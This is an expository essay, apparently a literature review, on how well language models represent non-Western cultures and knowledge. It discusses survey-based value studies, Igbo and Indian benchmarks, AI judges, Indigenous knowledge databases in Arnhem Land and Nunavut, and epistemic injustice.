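$$\text{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}},$$

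in which the top line adds the spread of answers from repeating a question to the spread from rewording it, and the bottom line is the spread between different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that noise swamps the difference the researchers hoped to measure. It was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs they could score, or 42%. Merely changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on their map, about as far as the distance between some countries.

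This undermines rankings of models more than it undermines the claim that they all lean the same way. The ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another. If a dozen models all gave much the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio could be huge, however clear the lean was. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including Chinese ones, were in its self-expression half.

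They couldn't place the other two models because those models refused some questions. Llama 3.1 gave no answer on whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, gave no answer about national pride. Questions like these separate cultures most clearly on the map, and they are also the ones that safety training is most likely to make a model avoid.

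Researchers have found the same general lean with different questions and with models from the United States, Europe and China. "Western" is a loose label for it, because the self-expression half of the published map also includes Japan and Uruguay, and the ten models were widely scattered within that half. Neither a precise position for one model nor a ranking based on one wording is reliable. The cause of the lean is uncertain. Tao and colleagues attributed it to the training data, but Nguyen and Ahmad point out that training on Chinese or Arabic text did not reliably move models towards China or the Arab world. That result doesn't settle whether training data is the cause, because such models normally also learn from a lot of English text, and all the questions were in English.

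### Translated tests and local ones

For a sorghum grower in western Kenya, a chatbot's knowledge of the region may matter more than its answers about abortion. Researchers test knowledge with benchmarks, and the cheapest way to make a benchmark in a new language is to machine-translate an English one.

Translated tests can be badly flawed. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three linguists check samples from 12 Icelandic test sets. The linguists found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test. In a translation of MMLU, a widely used exam across school and university subjects, fewer than 10% of the sampled items were valid, though they checked only 28. By contrast, they found no severely flawed items in a sample from WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

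A claim that humans translated a test does not guarantee its quality. Belebele, a reading test, was supposedly translated entirely by experts, but one of its Icelandic questions lists countries as possible answers and gives the correct one, Turkey, as *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some of the translators used translation software without saying so. Machine translation into most African languages is probably worse, since Icelandic has an unusually large online presence for its number of speakers.

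Even a flawless translation of a test keeps the original's assumptions about what is worth asking. Questions from local people can have the same fault. Locals contributed questions about everyday life to the benchmark BLEnD. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that BLEnD asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Someone presumably produced the question by filling in a template.

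### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues built a benchmark, CAB-Igbo, from Igbo community sources. Igbo is a language of southern Nigeria with about 30 million speakers. The benchmark has 296 questions on kinship, food, funerals, festivals, etiquette and proverbs, each in English and Igbo. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. Native speakers checked every question, and the team revised or dropped any that the speakers couldn't agree on.

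Each question comes in two forms, one where the model picks from four answers and one where it writes an explanation of two to four sentences. The wrong options are meant to reveal particular mistakes, such as making a Western assumption, generalising about Africa, or choosing a custom that belongs to another ethnic group.

Eight models were far better at choosing the right option than at explaining. On 59 questions tested both ways, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight, chose correctly 97.2% of the time and explained correctly 26.0% of the time. No other model explained correctly more than 4.5% of the time.

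Some of the wrong options may have been too easy to rule out. One question is about a proverb on sharing with the extended family before the immediate household. In the Western option, people must divide resources into strictly equal individual portions, "disregarding family hierarchies, to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knew nothing about the Igbo could guess that this isn't a proverb. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% on multiple choice in English, which suggests that it was using clues in the options.

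Fluent language did not indicate cultural knowledge either. Four models in the middle of the ranking scored at least 1.74 out of 2 for language quality but no more than 0.11 for cultural accuracy. For six of the eight models, accuracy did not differ significantly between English and Igbo. Poor Igbo partly explains the bad Igbo answers of the smallest models, which broke down into repetition, but most of the models also lacked the knowledge in English. Their accuracy in English was so low that a drop in Igbo would be hard to detect. Only Gemini was more accurate in Igbo, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.24 in English, perhaps because the Igbo question helped it find what it had learned from Igbo text.

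These numbers depend on the judgment of one Igbo linguist, who marked all 1,415 explanations and judged 93% of those in English to be mainly invented. The linguist also gave every answer the same score for accuracy as for richness of cultural detail, though the two were supposed to be marked separately. Uzor and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can't be culturally rich, but a brief correct answer could surely score higher for accuracy than for detail. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between 87% and 2% is so wide that a more lenient marker would be unlikely to close it.

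### Two tests of India

Two Indian benchmarks give conflicting results on whether a model built for Indian languages does better on questions about India. One of them, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, has six parts, which cover culture, social bias (including caste), safety and school knowledge. On cultural knowledge, Sarvam-M, an Indian model, scored 60%, while four general models scored between 10% and 30%. The ministry concludes that models need specific training on Indian material.

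The trial is much too small to support that. Each model answered only five of the 300 cultural questions. When the researchers converted the marks to passes and fails, Sarvam-M passed three and the weakest model passed none. If the models were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 17% of the time.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a test of 3,471 questions. A newer Sarvam model answered 48.7% correctly in English, against 62.2% for Google's Gemma 4, a general model of similar size. Gemma 4 also led in all nine Indian languages tested, and it did better in Hindi than in English. The result shows that a developer can't count on Indian data to produce a model that beats a strong general one. It doesn't show that the data are useless, because the two models differ in design as well as training.

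Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions for the IndicQuest test from Indian textbooks, exam guides and reference books, and people reviewed them. GPT-5.4 Mini then translated the English set into 19 Indian languages, so the questions are the same in every language. Gemini scored highest, at 86.9%, but having written the questions may have helped it.

Both benchmarks test mainstream Indian knowledge. The ministry's category of cultural knowledge consists of the constitution, public health schemes, political history, farm prices and state government. IndicQuest includes questions about folk songs and the weapon that Shivaji, the founder of the Maratha kingdom, used to stab an enemy general, but also about the date a legal definition of "electronic record" took effect. Every answer had to appear word for word in a book. Such tests can show whether a model has learned what Indian schools teach,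 but little about whether it has learned what villagers know and no textbook records. Ayurveda, India's traditional medicine, has a separate benchmark.

### Is a country a culture?

Most of the survey studies treat each country as one culture, which is convenient because the survey data are organised by country. There are more Igbo speakers than people in most countries, but the Inglehart–Welzel map includes them in a single point for Nigeria, whose borders the British drew. How closely a model matches such a national average would be an odd measure of how colonial the model is, because colonial borders determine whose answers are averaged.

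An average can also be an answer that nobody gave. If half of a country rates divorce at 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half rates it at 9, the average is 5. Daryani and colleagues convert each set of predicted answers to its average, so they would give a perfect score to a model that predicted that everyone would answer 5. Zhou and colleagues compare the whole spread of answers, so they would detect the mistake.

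As a partial remedy, *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) sorts countries into single-culture and multi-culture groups by how ethnically mixed they are before comparing them with models. But people of the same ethnicity can still hold different views depending on their age, class or religion.

Differences within a country are harder to test for than they seem. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as people from Imo, whose dialect is close to standard Igbo, or from Ebonyi, whose dialect is less well recorded. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. The correct option was the same for both states, so the test could not show whether a model knew how they differ, though Uzor and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the models attach no local knowledge to the names. For most practical purposes, a country is a reasonable first approximation, as long as nobody mistakes its average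 for the views of a particular community.

### Can an AI mark the answers?

Multiple-choice tests hide too much, and having people mark written answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's marks with their linguist's on 1,238 answers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini's marks were far too high. Some of that gap could reflect an unusually strict linguist, but Gemini itself had explained only 26% of these cultural matters correctly, so it was poorly qualified to mark answers about them. The ministry's cultural test had a similar weakness, because its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models tested and scored 20%.

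An AI judge is more useful when it has a short correct answer to compare with. Jain and colleagues also tried simple software that accepted an answer only if it contained the exact expected words, and scores fell by 17 to 25 points. They fell most when the answer was an Indian word with several accepted spellings, such as *Waghnakh* or *Vagh Nakh*, because the software marked a different spelling wrong while the AI judge could accept it. Both methods ranked the models in almost the same order.

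Even with a textbook to check against, however, software was unreliable for checking question quality. Gemini had approved every question that reached IndicQuest's three human reviewers, who rejected 20% to 25% of them. There is often no textbook on Igbo funerals, and Uzor and colleagues could afford one marker for a fifth of their questions.

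## What is lost when knowledge becomes data

A benchmark of Igbo customs works only if someone can write down how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces, and a stranger can then learn it from the page. For most of the questions in CAB-Igbo that is probably possible. Some scholars doubt that all knowledge can travel this way, however carefully people record it and however fairly developers filter the results. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

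1. Data must be detachable. Someone has to record them in a fixed form that other people can copy, take elsewhere and read without the person who supplied them.
2. Some knowledge depends on a place, a speaker, a relationship or an occasion.
3. Therefore turning such knowledge into data changes it, or leaves out what made it knowledge.

Knowledge can depend on context in several ways. The meaning of "the spring behind us" depends on where it is said. The authority of a ruling on who may sing a certain song may depend on one elder. Knowing how thick a batter should be depends on having made some. Recording affects each of these differently, so the argument needs testing on particular cases.

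### An article, a recipe, a kinship rule and a ceremony

A journal article about a sorghum trial is the easiest case, because its authors write it for strangers. They describe the soil, rainfall and method so that someone in another country can judge the result without meeting them. Published research still leaves things out. *Aboriginal Knowledge Traditions in Digital Environments* (Christie, 2005) quotes the mathematician Carl Allendoerfer on his colleagues' "well-kept trade secret" that they often guess a theorem first and then look for axioms to support it. But a reader can check a published proof without knowing how the theorem was found. Learning to do research depends heavily on working beside other researchers, but people elsewhere can mostly use the results without that contact.

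A recipe loses more when it becomes data. In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird recounts a conversation with an African scholar whose friend in Switzerland wanted to learn ancestral food practices from her grandmother in Nigeria. The scholar thought a translation app would solve the problem. Bird asked which of more than 20 Yoruba dialects the app would use, and how it would handle ingredients with no English name or remarks that only make sense within a family. These are good objections to the app, but they are weaker objections to recording the recipe. If the grandmother listed her ingredients and someone filmed her hands, her granddaughter would have most of what she needed to cook the dish. No one would be there to tell her that the batter was too thin, though an experienced cook could manage without that.

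In Arnhem Land, a region of northern Australia, everyone belongs to a named group, or "skin", that determines how they are related to everyone else. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) describes how Steven Bird, a computer scientist and linguist, spent most of a year learning the words for these relationships. He recited them like multiplication tables and quizzed himself on what to call his cross-cousin's uncle. A table could hold all the kinship rules, and a computer could apply them without mistakes, but neither could give a stranger the relationships that make the rules useful. Bird had a place in the system only after a local elder adopted him as her son. Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder, explains that outsiders who call him "Dean" in his own community are being rude, because the name ignores how they are related to him.

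Recording can still help the relationship. Bird first built an app that stored a portrait of each new acquaintance along with the right words for them, but asking for a portrait felt too uncomfortable. A year later, he and Yibarbuk realised that a selfie of both people would be better. Bird and the other person would agree on what to call each other, then he would take the picture and record a short conversation to listen to later. People were happy to take part.

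Restricted ceremonies seem to be the strongest case for the argument that something is lost when knowledge becomes data. A film preserves the songs and movements, but if only certain people may see them, a film that anyone can watch breaks a rule that is part of the ceremony. The problem is who can open the recording rather than the recording itself, since Christie reports that Aboriginal people carry cassettes of secret and sacred stories in their ceremonial bags. Some also film ceremonies so that leaders who could not attend can check that the right people did things properly.

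The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about data in general. Hospitals, for example, hold much data that strangers can't read. The premise is much closer to the truth for data used to train a public chatbot, because anyone who can use the chatbot can ask about what it learned.

### How a database strips a practice down

In *Indigenous Knowledge and the Politics of Classification* (2002), the political scientist Arun Agrawal gave the best-known account of how this loss happens. Development agencies had begun to collect Indigenous practices in databases so that people elsewhere could use them. Agrawal described three steps, which he called particularisation, validation and generalisation.

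Suppose a herbalist treats fevers with a certain bark. She gathers it after the rains, from trees she has known for years, and says a prayer over each patient. Someone compiling a database first isolates the useful part, which seems to be the bark. Scientists then validate it by testing whether an extract brings down a fever. Finally, the compiler generalises it in an entry for clinics anywhere, listing the tree, the dose and the use.

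Each step is sensible on its own, and clinics shouldn't hand out untested bark. But the compiler isolates the bark before anyone has tested which details matter. If bark gathered after the rains is weaker, the dose in the database may be dangerous in the dry season. The prayer presumably doesn't affect the fever, but it may be why patients come back when the fever returns. Agrawal worried that databases remove the details that made a practice work, and that they mainly benefit people who can use databases.

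Agrawal's account does not depend on Indigenous knowledge being a special kind of knowledge. In an earlier article from 1995, he argued against sharply separating Indigenous knowledge from science. Someone who reduced a Welsh farmer's feel for the weather to a rule about cloud height would probably lose something in much the same way.

### Christie and Verran's databases

Michael Christie, who had taught for years in Aboriginal schools in Arnhem Land, and Helen Verran, a philosopher of science, encountered the problem while trying to build such databases. In 2003, they and Waymamba Gaykamangu, a colleague at Charles Darwin University, began a project on Aboriginal knowledge of the environment. At first they planned to return archived records, such as plant collections, to the people the records came from.

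Christie found that the records had lost much of what mattered. When the Yolngu, Aboriginal people of north-east Arnhem Land, talk about a plant, it matters where the plant is growing, who is telling the story and why now, and how it connects to kin, song and ceremony. The database entry gives only a species and its use as food or medicine, and it is the same whoever reads it and whenever they do. Yingiya Guyula, a Yolngu man, told the researchers that the land was his database. He paced around the room as he described how each place spoke of the ancestors who had formed it.

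A database's categories can also come to shape how its users see the world, which Christie calls "grooving", a term borrowed from the sociologist Geoffrey Bowker. Crocodiles and algal blooms are both sacred emblems for the Yolngu, but crocodiles are more likely to get into a database because outsiders find them more exciting. A researcher who relied on the database might then conclude that the Yolngu care more about crocodiles. A language model trained on it would learn the same proportions, with no experience of the place to check them against.

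In *Computer Databases and Aboriginal Knowledge*, Christie concludes that databases contain information but no knowledge. On this account, knowledge is something people perform together, and a recording is only a trace of an earlier performance. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because it implies that libraries contain no knowledge either. Its more useful point is that a recording needs people who can do something with it. In *Aboriginal Knowledge Traditions in Digital Environments*, Christie also contrasts Western facts, which are true "anywhere and always", with Aboriginal truth claims, which depend on who is speaking and when. But Christie also accepts there that all knowledge is local, which would include science, so the contrast can only be one of degree.

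A Yolngu word can name a person, a place, a ceremony and an object at once. Suppose one word names a woman, a waterhole and a song. In an ordinary database with separate fields for people, places and songs, a search for places finds only the waterhole, and the connection that a Yolngu teacher wants to explain is lost. Programmers at the Galiwin'ku Knowledge Centre tried to solve this by building a database with 42 levels to match how Yolngu people think about nature. Christie considered that impossible and instead proposed a single field for every kind of description, so that one search would find all three.

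The drawback is that nobody can ask for waterholes alone. That matters little in a family's collection, where people know roughly what they are looking for. But this approach would be unworkable for a web crawl of billions of pages, which may be why developers are unlikely to copy it.

In *Software for Educating Aboriginal Children about Place* (2006), Verran describes a design based on this idea, called TAMI, for texts, audio, movies and images. Those four file types are its only built-in categories. Users drag files into whatever groupings they like, and people who can't read can search by picture. To show why it is needed, Verran describes a DVD by Mängay, a Yolngu man who had travelled around the edge of the Arafura Swamp with a friend and a camera. In each of its 17 short films, Mängay stands in a place and talks about its history and who is responsible for it. He told only stories that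 outsiders may hear. He wanted young Yolngu to learn about places they had never seen, and he wanted mining and pipeline companies to stop leaving out people who should have had a say.

Verran worries that the DVD always plays the same films in the same form. Mängay would choose different stories for his relatives and for a mining engineer, but a viewer might take the DVD as the definitive account of each place. TAMI would let people rearrange the films and add their own. This is a fair criticism of a DVD, though Mängay might have wanted the engineer to get an account that nobody could rearrange.

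Verran also suggests, more speculatively, that children might learn better by dealing with the clash between a computer's categories and Yolngu ones. She bases this on conversations about twenty years earlier with about 250 children, roughly half of them Yoruba speakers in Nigeria and half English speakers in Australia. For instance, she asked whether the amount of water changed when someone poured it from one glass into two containers. She argues that Yoruba and English start from different ideas of what there is to count, and she found that children fluent in both reasoned best about quantity. But the bilingual children came from privileged middle-class families and went to a university's campus school, so their advantages at home may explain the result. TAMI was only a proof of concept, so there was no evidence that it helped anyone learn.

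### What Bird objects to in language technology

Practical work also changed Bird's mind. He arrived in Arnhem Land hoping to collect a million words of transcribed speech in Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers, and to build all the usual language technology for it. People didn't turn up to his recording sessions, or politely drifted away. Over three years he and his colleagues ran six two-week workshops on language and technology, and nobody ever said they needed machine translation.

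In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Bird criticises engineers for calling languages like Kunwinjku "zero resource", meaning that a computer must learn them from recordings alone, or from recordings with translations. Bird describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for only this material and did not want the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of sounds. Bird replies that there is "always a wordlist", and usually a speaker who could be asked. An engineer could defend the experiment as a deliberate restriction, as in studies of how infants learn, and Bird later accepted the phrase for research on children. But calling the language itself "zero resource" wrongly implies that nobody knows anything about it.

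"Gold data" are clean recordings of one person speaking without interruption, each with an exact transcript. To get them, researchers remove the gestures, overlaps and background that help people understand one another. An exact transcript also preserves every stumble, though speakers would often rather leave behind a good example of how to talk.

Even an accurate translation can mislead. Bird once invited Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, a ranger who taught him Kunwinjku, to come and do "language work". The rangers burst out laughing, because the Kunwinjku verb covers physical labour and ceremonial duties, and Bird was proposing to sit in the shade with notebooks and tea. (A good dictionary could include this, of course. Bird explains it in a few lines of English.)

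Bird objects to the term "unwritten language" because it defines a language by what it lacks and makes writing seem the obvious remedy. But writing is not always welcome. A standard spelling for Kunwinjku made some people less confident, because they now knew there was a correct way to write and that they didn't know it.

### Oral vernaculars and contact languages

Bird and Yibarbuk divide the world's languages into institutional ones, which have standard spelling and widespread literacy, and oral ones, which people use mainly for local life.

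| Group | Number of languages |
|---|---|
| Institutional | 490 |
| Oral, and children learn them | 5,241 |
| Oral, and children no longer learn them | 1,437 |

Bird gives round figures of 500 institutional languages and 6,500 oral vernaculars. People who speak an oral vernacular normally also use a contact language with outsiders, such as Aboriginal English in western Arnhem Land. Bird thinks developers should build speech recognition and machine translation for contact languages, including regional kinds of English that current software handles badly, and should approach the vernaculars differently.

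*Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) gives the example of a tsunami warning. Software can translate the warning between standard languages, and local people who know a contact language can then pass it on in their own languages. They can also correct advice that doesn't suit local conditions, whereas even a perfect translation would repeat the mistake. On the Indonesian island of Flores, "run to higher ground" could send villagers into landslides. During a health emergency, telling Aboriginal families in crowded houses to stand apart was less useful than telling them to stay in their family groups.

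The sorghum cooperative fits this picture quite well. Many farmers in western Kenya speak another language at home and Swahili to traders from elsewhere, so better Swahili software would help them even if it never supported their first language.

But the languages don't divide this neatly. The oral group includes 1,637 languages, almost a quarter of the total, that the underlying scale classes as "developing", which means that some of their speakers already read and write them in a standard form. It also includes 330 dormant languages that nobody speaks fluently, and the descendants of their speakers may have little except old recordings and word lists. And someone who speaks the contact language badly, as many grandparents do, gains little from software that only works in that language. Bird's rule is a sensible default for choosing technology, but it isn't a good reason to refuse a community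 that wants something else.

### Eighteen stops in Arnhem Land

Bird's main example comes from Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people that for five months of the year can be reached only by light plane. Residents already gave visitors tours, partly so that nobody would disturb a sacred site by accident. Bird asked Guymala for one and turned on a recorder. Guymala objected that Bird already knew the place, so Bird asked him to pretend otherwise.

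Bird then recorded eight guides, one at a time, along the same route of 18 stops, including a pandanus grove, a spring, a dreaming site (a place linked to ancestral beings), the solar panels and the founder's grave. At each stop he asked in Kunwinjku or English what something was, and the guide told him whatever a newcomer ought to know. The tours lasted six to 24 minutes each and about 101 minutes in total, which averages about 42 seconds per guide at each stop, including the walking. Afterwards Bird repeated recordings phrase by phrase while Guymala corrected him. The guides enjoyed the tours, and one asked to do his again. Nobody minded that others had already explained the same things.

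Bird describes the result as "not stand-alone", because the recordings are meaningful only in the places where people made them. A newcomer is supposed to walk the route with a phone, listen, and ask a local person about anything that is still unclear.

The recordings keep some of their meaning elsewhere. Bird transcribed them all, and published what four guides said in the pandanus grove. A reader who knows no Kunwinjku can pick out the borrowed words "basket" and "colour", and one with a dictionary could learn a good deal about weaving. Photographs and coordinates would show which plant a guide was pointing at. Bird suggests adding both, but insists that the collection still couldn't be meaningfully moved elsewhere.

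The better reason for keeping the recordings tied to the place is that Bird left them incomplete so newcomers would have to talk to residents. A version complete enough to use alone in Sydney would be better data, but it would give newcomers no reason to ask anyone in Kabulwarnamyo. The tours therefore show that people can choose to tie a record to a place, but not that a record usable elsewhere was impossible.

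### Relational language technology

Earlier researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, treated language first as a set of rules and later as strings of data. In Bird's alternative, Relational NLP, researchers would treat language as something people do together in a particular place, and build tools that help them do it.

For the woman in Switzerland, this means an app that helps with the occasional word while she and her grandmother talk in a mixture of Yoruba and English. An app that interpreted everything would leave her no reason to learn. In Kabulwarnamyo, a phone could detect where a learner was standing, estimate how much Kunwinjku they knew, and suggest something to say. Bird also sees a use for translation between neighbouring languages whose speakers share a landscape and way of life, because these languages have words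 for many of the same things. The measure of success would be whether young people and newcomers learned from those who know, and whether people looked after the land, rather than how many languages a system covered.

Bird admits that the tours lack the reproducibility, scalability and general results that most engineers expect. The evidence is also thin by less demanding standards. The main learner was a professional linguist who had spent years in the region, and Bird doesn't report how much anyone else learned from the recordings. It would help to know whether a new nurse or teacher who used them spoke more Kunwinjku after six months than one who didn't. Still, residents took part eagerly in the tours after the million-word plan had failed, which is useful evidence about what they wanted.

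### When the loss is worth accepting

Every recording loses context, including a scientific one, but how much it loses depends partly on how many people remain who can fill in the rest. People can restore what is missing from science much more easily, because thousands of universities train students to read a report of a sorghum trial, and a language model may learn from textbooks and arguments that explain the same methods. Only about 50 people can explain what a guide meant at the pandanus grove.

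This also gives people a reason to record. Christie reports that at a workshop in Darwin, a researcher warned some Larrakia women, whose people's land includes the city, that Indigenous knowledge lives in country and not in computers. The women answered, "That's all very well", but their elders were getting old and the teenagers weren't interested in learning from them. They wanted to preserve some of the knowledge before it was too late. Joe Neparrnga, who managed the Galiwin'ku Knowledge Centre, saw photographs from the 1930s and 1940s as a way of "filling the gap" that missionaries had left in religious life. In Vanuatu, the fixed form of a recording was an advantage for two older men who disagreed about a ceremonial headdress. They settled it by watching an old film at the cultural centre.

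*The Birth of the Living Archive*, by Christie, Devlin and Bow, describes the warm welcome for a digital collection based on several thousand books made in Aboriginal languages between 1973 and 2000. Griffith Review's *Digital dreaming* describes two cultural leaders in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia, who asked for help teaching young people to tell their stories with digital media, partly because knowledge was disappearing so fast. In *Using/designing digital technologies of representation in Aboriginal Australian knowledge practices*, Verran and Christie (2007) found that one elder resisted the way digital tools represent knowledge but used that feature for political ends when dealing with other Australians.

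None of these people were asking a company to train a chatbot. They wanted recordings that their own relatives could use, and Verran and Christie report that such groups want technology to help ensure that "history stays in-place". Their requests are a strong reply to anyone who thinks Indigenous knowledge should never go into a computer, but a weak argument for adding it to an open training set. (Who may agree to that is a separate question.)

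Another reply is that models no longer have to learn from text alone. A model trained on video can take in a cook's hands, a speaker's tone and the shape of a leaf, which answers many of Bird's complaints about transcripts. Location data could add where each recording took place, but coordinates are a limited substitute for a place. *Bridging the geospatial gap* (Briggs, Burfurd and colleagues, 2020), written by a team that included Aboriginal elders, finds that digital maps and spatial databases serve Indigenous knowledge of place poorly. Data will capture more as recording improves, but better recording can't make a model someone's relative, with the obligations that come with a kinship term.

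### A taxonomy built with Inuit partners

A recent Canadian project is a hard case for both sides, because Inuit people helped to design the categories. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds references to Indigenous knowledge in research about the Arctic. The work grew out of a partnership of more than ten years with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society in Nunavut. At a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay in January 2024, Inuit participants explained what the animals mean for their food, culture and livelihoods. They and the researchers then developed a taxonomy in calls and meetings that continued until December 2025. Its nine domains include governance, food, health, land, and the people who hold knowledge.

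The partners also wanted to preserve Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit language variety, and to credit people properly, for instance when an elder created a new term. They evidently did not think recording knowledge necessarily ruins it. Christie's objection to preset categories is also weaker here, since Inuit partners defined terms in their own frame of reference. Still, the research project influenced some of the categories. The taxonomy includes "genomics monitoring" and "contaminants", which seem unlikely to have come up if hunters had drawn up the list alone.

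The researchers applied the taxonomy to 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages in all, using several methods. One program looked for names of communities, organisations, places and kinds of knowledge, and found more than 100,000. A commercial language-model service pulled out over 64,000 phrases on subjects such as Inuit law. A third method turned each sentence into a list of numbers, $s$, and compared it with the average, $p$, for a set of terms that represented a category:

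$$\text{similarity}=\frac{s\cdot p}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

The software kept each sentence that scored above 0.5, along with the sentences before and after it. "Context" here means those two neighbouring sentences, whereas for Christie it included who was speaking, where, and to which relatives.

The checks so far are encouraging but limited. One expert reviewed 20% of the names the software found and accepted 94.87% of them. This shows the software can usually recognise something like "Inuit Circumpolar Council" as an Indigenous organisation, which is much easier than representing what its members know. The review didn't measure how many names the software missed. On the harder task of classifying sentences, three experts each checked 35. They judged 82 of the 105 (78%) useful to communities, but only 68 (65%) correctly categorised. All of these experts were researchers who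 work closely with Indigenous communities, and community members have not yet checked the results.

The software removed figures, tables and acknowledgements before the analysis. This is normal practice, but researchers often use acknowledgements to thank the elders and hunters who taught them, and the partners had asked for proper credit. The experts later said the project needed to make clear how much communities had contributed to each document. Azin and colleagues also noticed that the language-model service sometimes invented relationships or attributed them wrongly. A wrong attribution is a serious error when a statement's authority depends on who made it.

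The steps resemble those Agrawal describes. The software isolates phrases, experts validate them, and the researchers plan to use the result in a chatbot. But scientists had already done most of the isolating when they wrote the original reports, and the team deliberately left out sacred and undocumented knowledge. IKTRACE makes existing records of Inuit knowledge easier to find and correct, but it doesn't capture what those reports left out, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

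They hope that future AI systems will defer to sources that communities have approved, and credit them. Suppose someone asks one how to tell whether a muskox is sick. It could assemble an answer from thousands of extracted phrases, or it could quote an approved source and explain how to reach the people in Cambridge Bay who supplied it. The second answer is less convenient, but like the recordings in Kabulwarnamyo, it would give the person a reason to talk to someone who knows.

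## When discounting a body of knowledge is an injustice

A developer who builds a chatbot to quote Inuit sources on muskoxen has decided to take those sources seriously. Developers more often make the opposite decision, because they discard most of the text they collect and mark many possible answers wrong. This usually wrongs nobody, but when it does, it is an example of what philosophers call epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers.

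### Two ways to wrong a knower

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the term "epistemic injustice" well known and distinguished two kinds. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes one kind, in which a speaker gets less credibility than she deserves because the hearer is prejudiced. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic researchers later found alarmingly high levels of lead.

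Flint fits the definition of testimonial injustice only if officials doubted the residents because of who they were. An official who believed the complaints but denied them to protect someone's reputation was lying. That is also wrong, but it is not testimonial injustice, which is an honest misjudgement.

Hermeneutical injustice arises from missing concepts. Fricker defines it as "having some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because one's group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts. The standard example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's behaviour towards her, but could not make the official handling her unemployment claim understand why. Women planning a public meeting about such behaviour later needed a name for it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment". Kay and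 colleagues note that critics fault Fricker for giving too little credit to Black feminist scholars, who explored similar ideas earlier.

### Absence, doubt and prejudice

Suppose an agronomist is checking a farming dataset, and the sorghum growers say that one variety survives six weeks without rain. If nobody had asked the growers, their claim would merely be missing from the dataset. If the agronomist has good trials in which the plants died after three weeks, rejecting the claim is reasonable. But if the agronomist would have accepted the same claim, on the same evidence, from someone at a research station, the growers have probably suffered a testimonial injustice.

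According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020), Fricker's remedy is to notice when prejudice has lowered our opinion of a speaker and correct for it. A practical way to do this is to imagine the same claim coming from a different source. This can mislead, because the other source, such as a research station, may have earned more trust by being right more often.

People can also be prejudiced against a topic. *Epistemic Injustice in Philosophy* distinguishes testimonial injustice based on a speaker's identity from the kind based on what the speaker says, and describes how a field of discussion can become associated with a social group. A reviewer with nothing against Kenyans might still delete every answer that mentions ancestors. Deleting an answer is defensible if it claims that ancestors send the rain, but much less so if it gives an accurate date for the first rains and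 also includes a story about ancestors.

Knowledge can be missing from a dataset because of an injustice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists about a dozen kinds of epistemic injustice, including "testimonial smothering", in which speakers hold back because they expect a hostile reception. If agronomists have laughed at the growers for years, the growers may tell the next project nothing. The project's staff might then reasonably conclude that there was no local knowledge to record, because nothing in their data would show that the growers had held back.

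Some missing words are better described as a distributive epistemic injustice, an unfair sharing of goods such as education and information, than as a hermeneutical one. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* gives the example of isiZulu training data that lack terms for dinosaurs or evolution. This gap could hold back science teaching in isiZulu, but it is not a hermeneutical injustice because dinosaurs are not part of anyone's social experience. Fricker later recognised distributive injustice as a separate category, and it fits most gaps in training data better than either of her original two kinds.

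### Can a model be unjust?

Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, says without qualification that AI systems commit both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. But testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, and it is doubtful that a language model is one. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, describes language models as statistical mirrors that have no moral beliefs. If that is right, a model cannot commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. A model could be prejudiced if prejudice is only a tendency to treat people differently, with or without a belief behind it, but that definition would also cover simple devices, such as a soap dispenser that works better for some people than for others.

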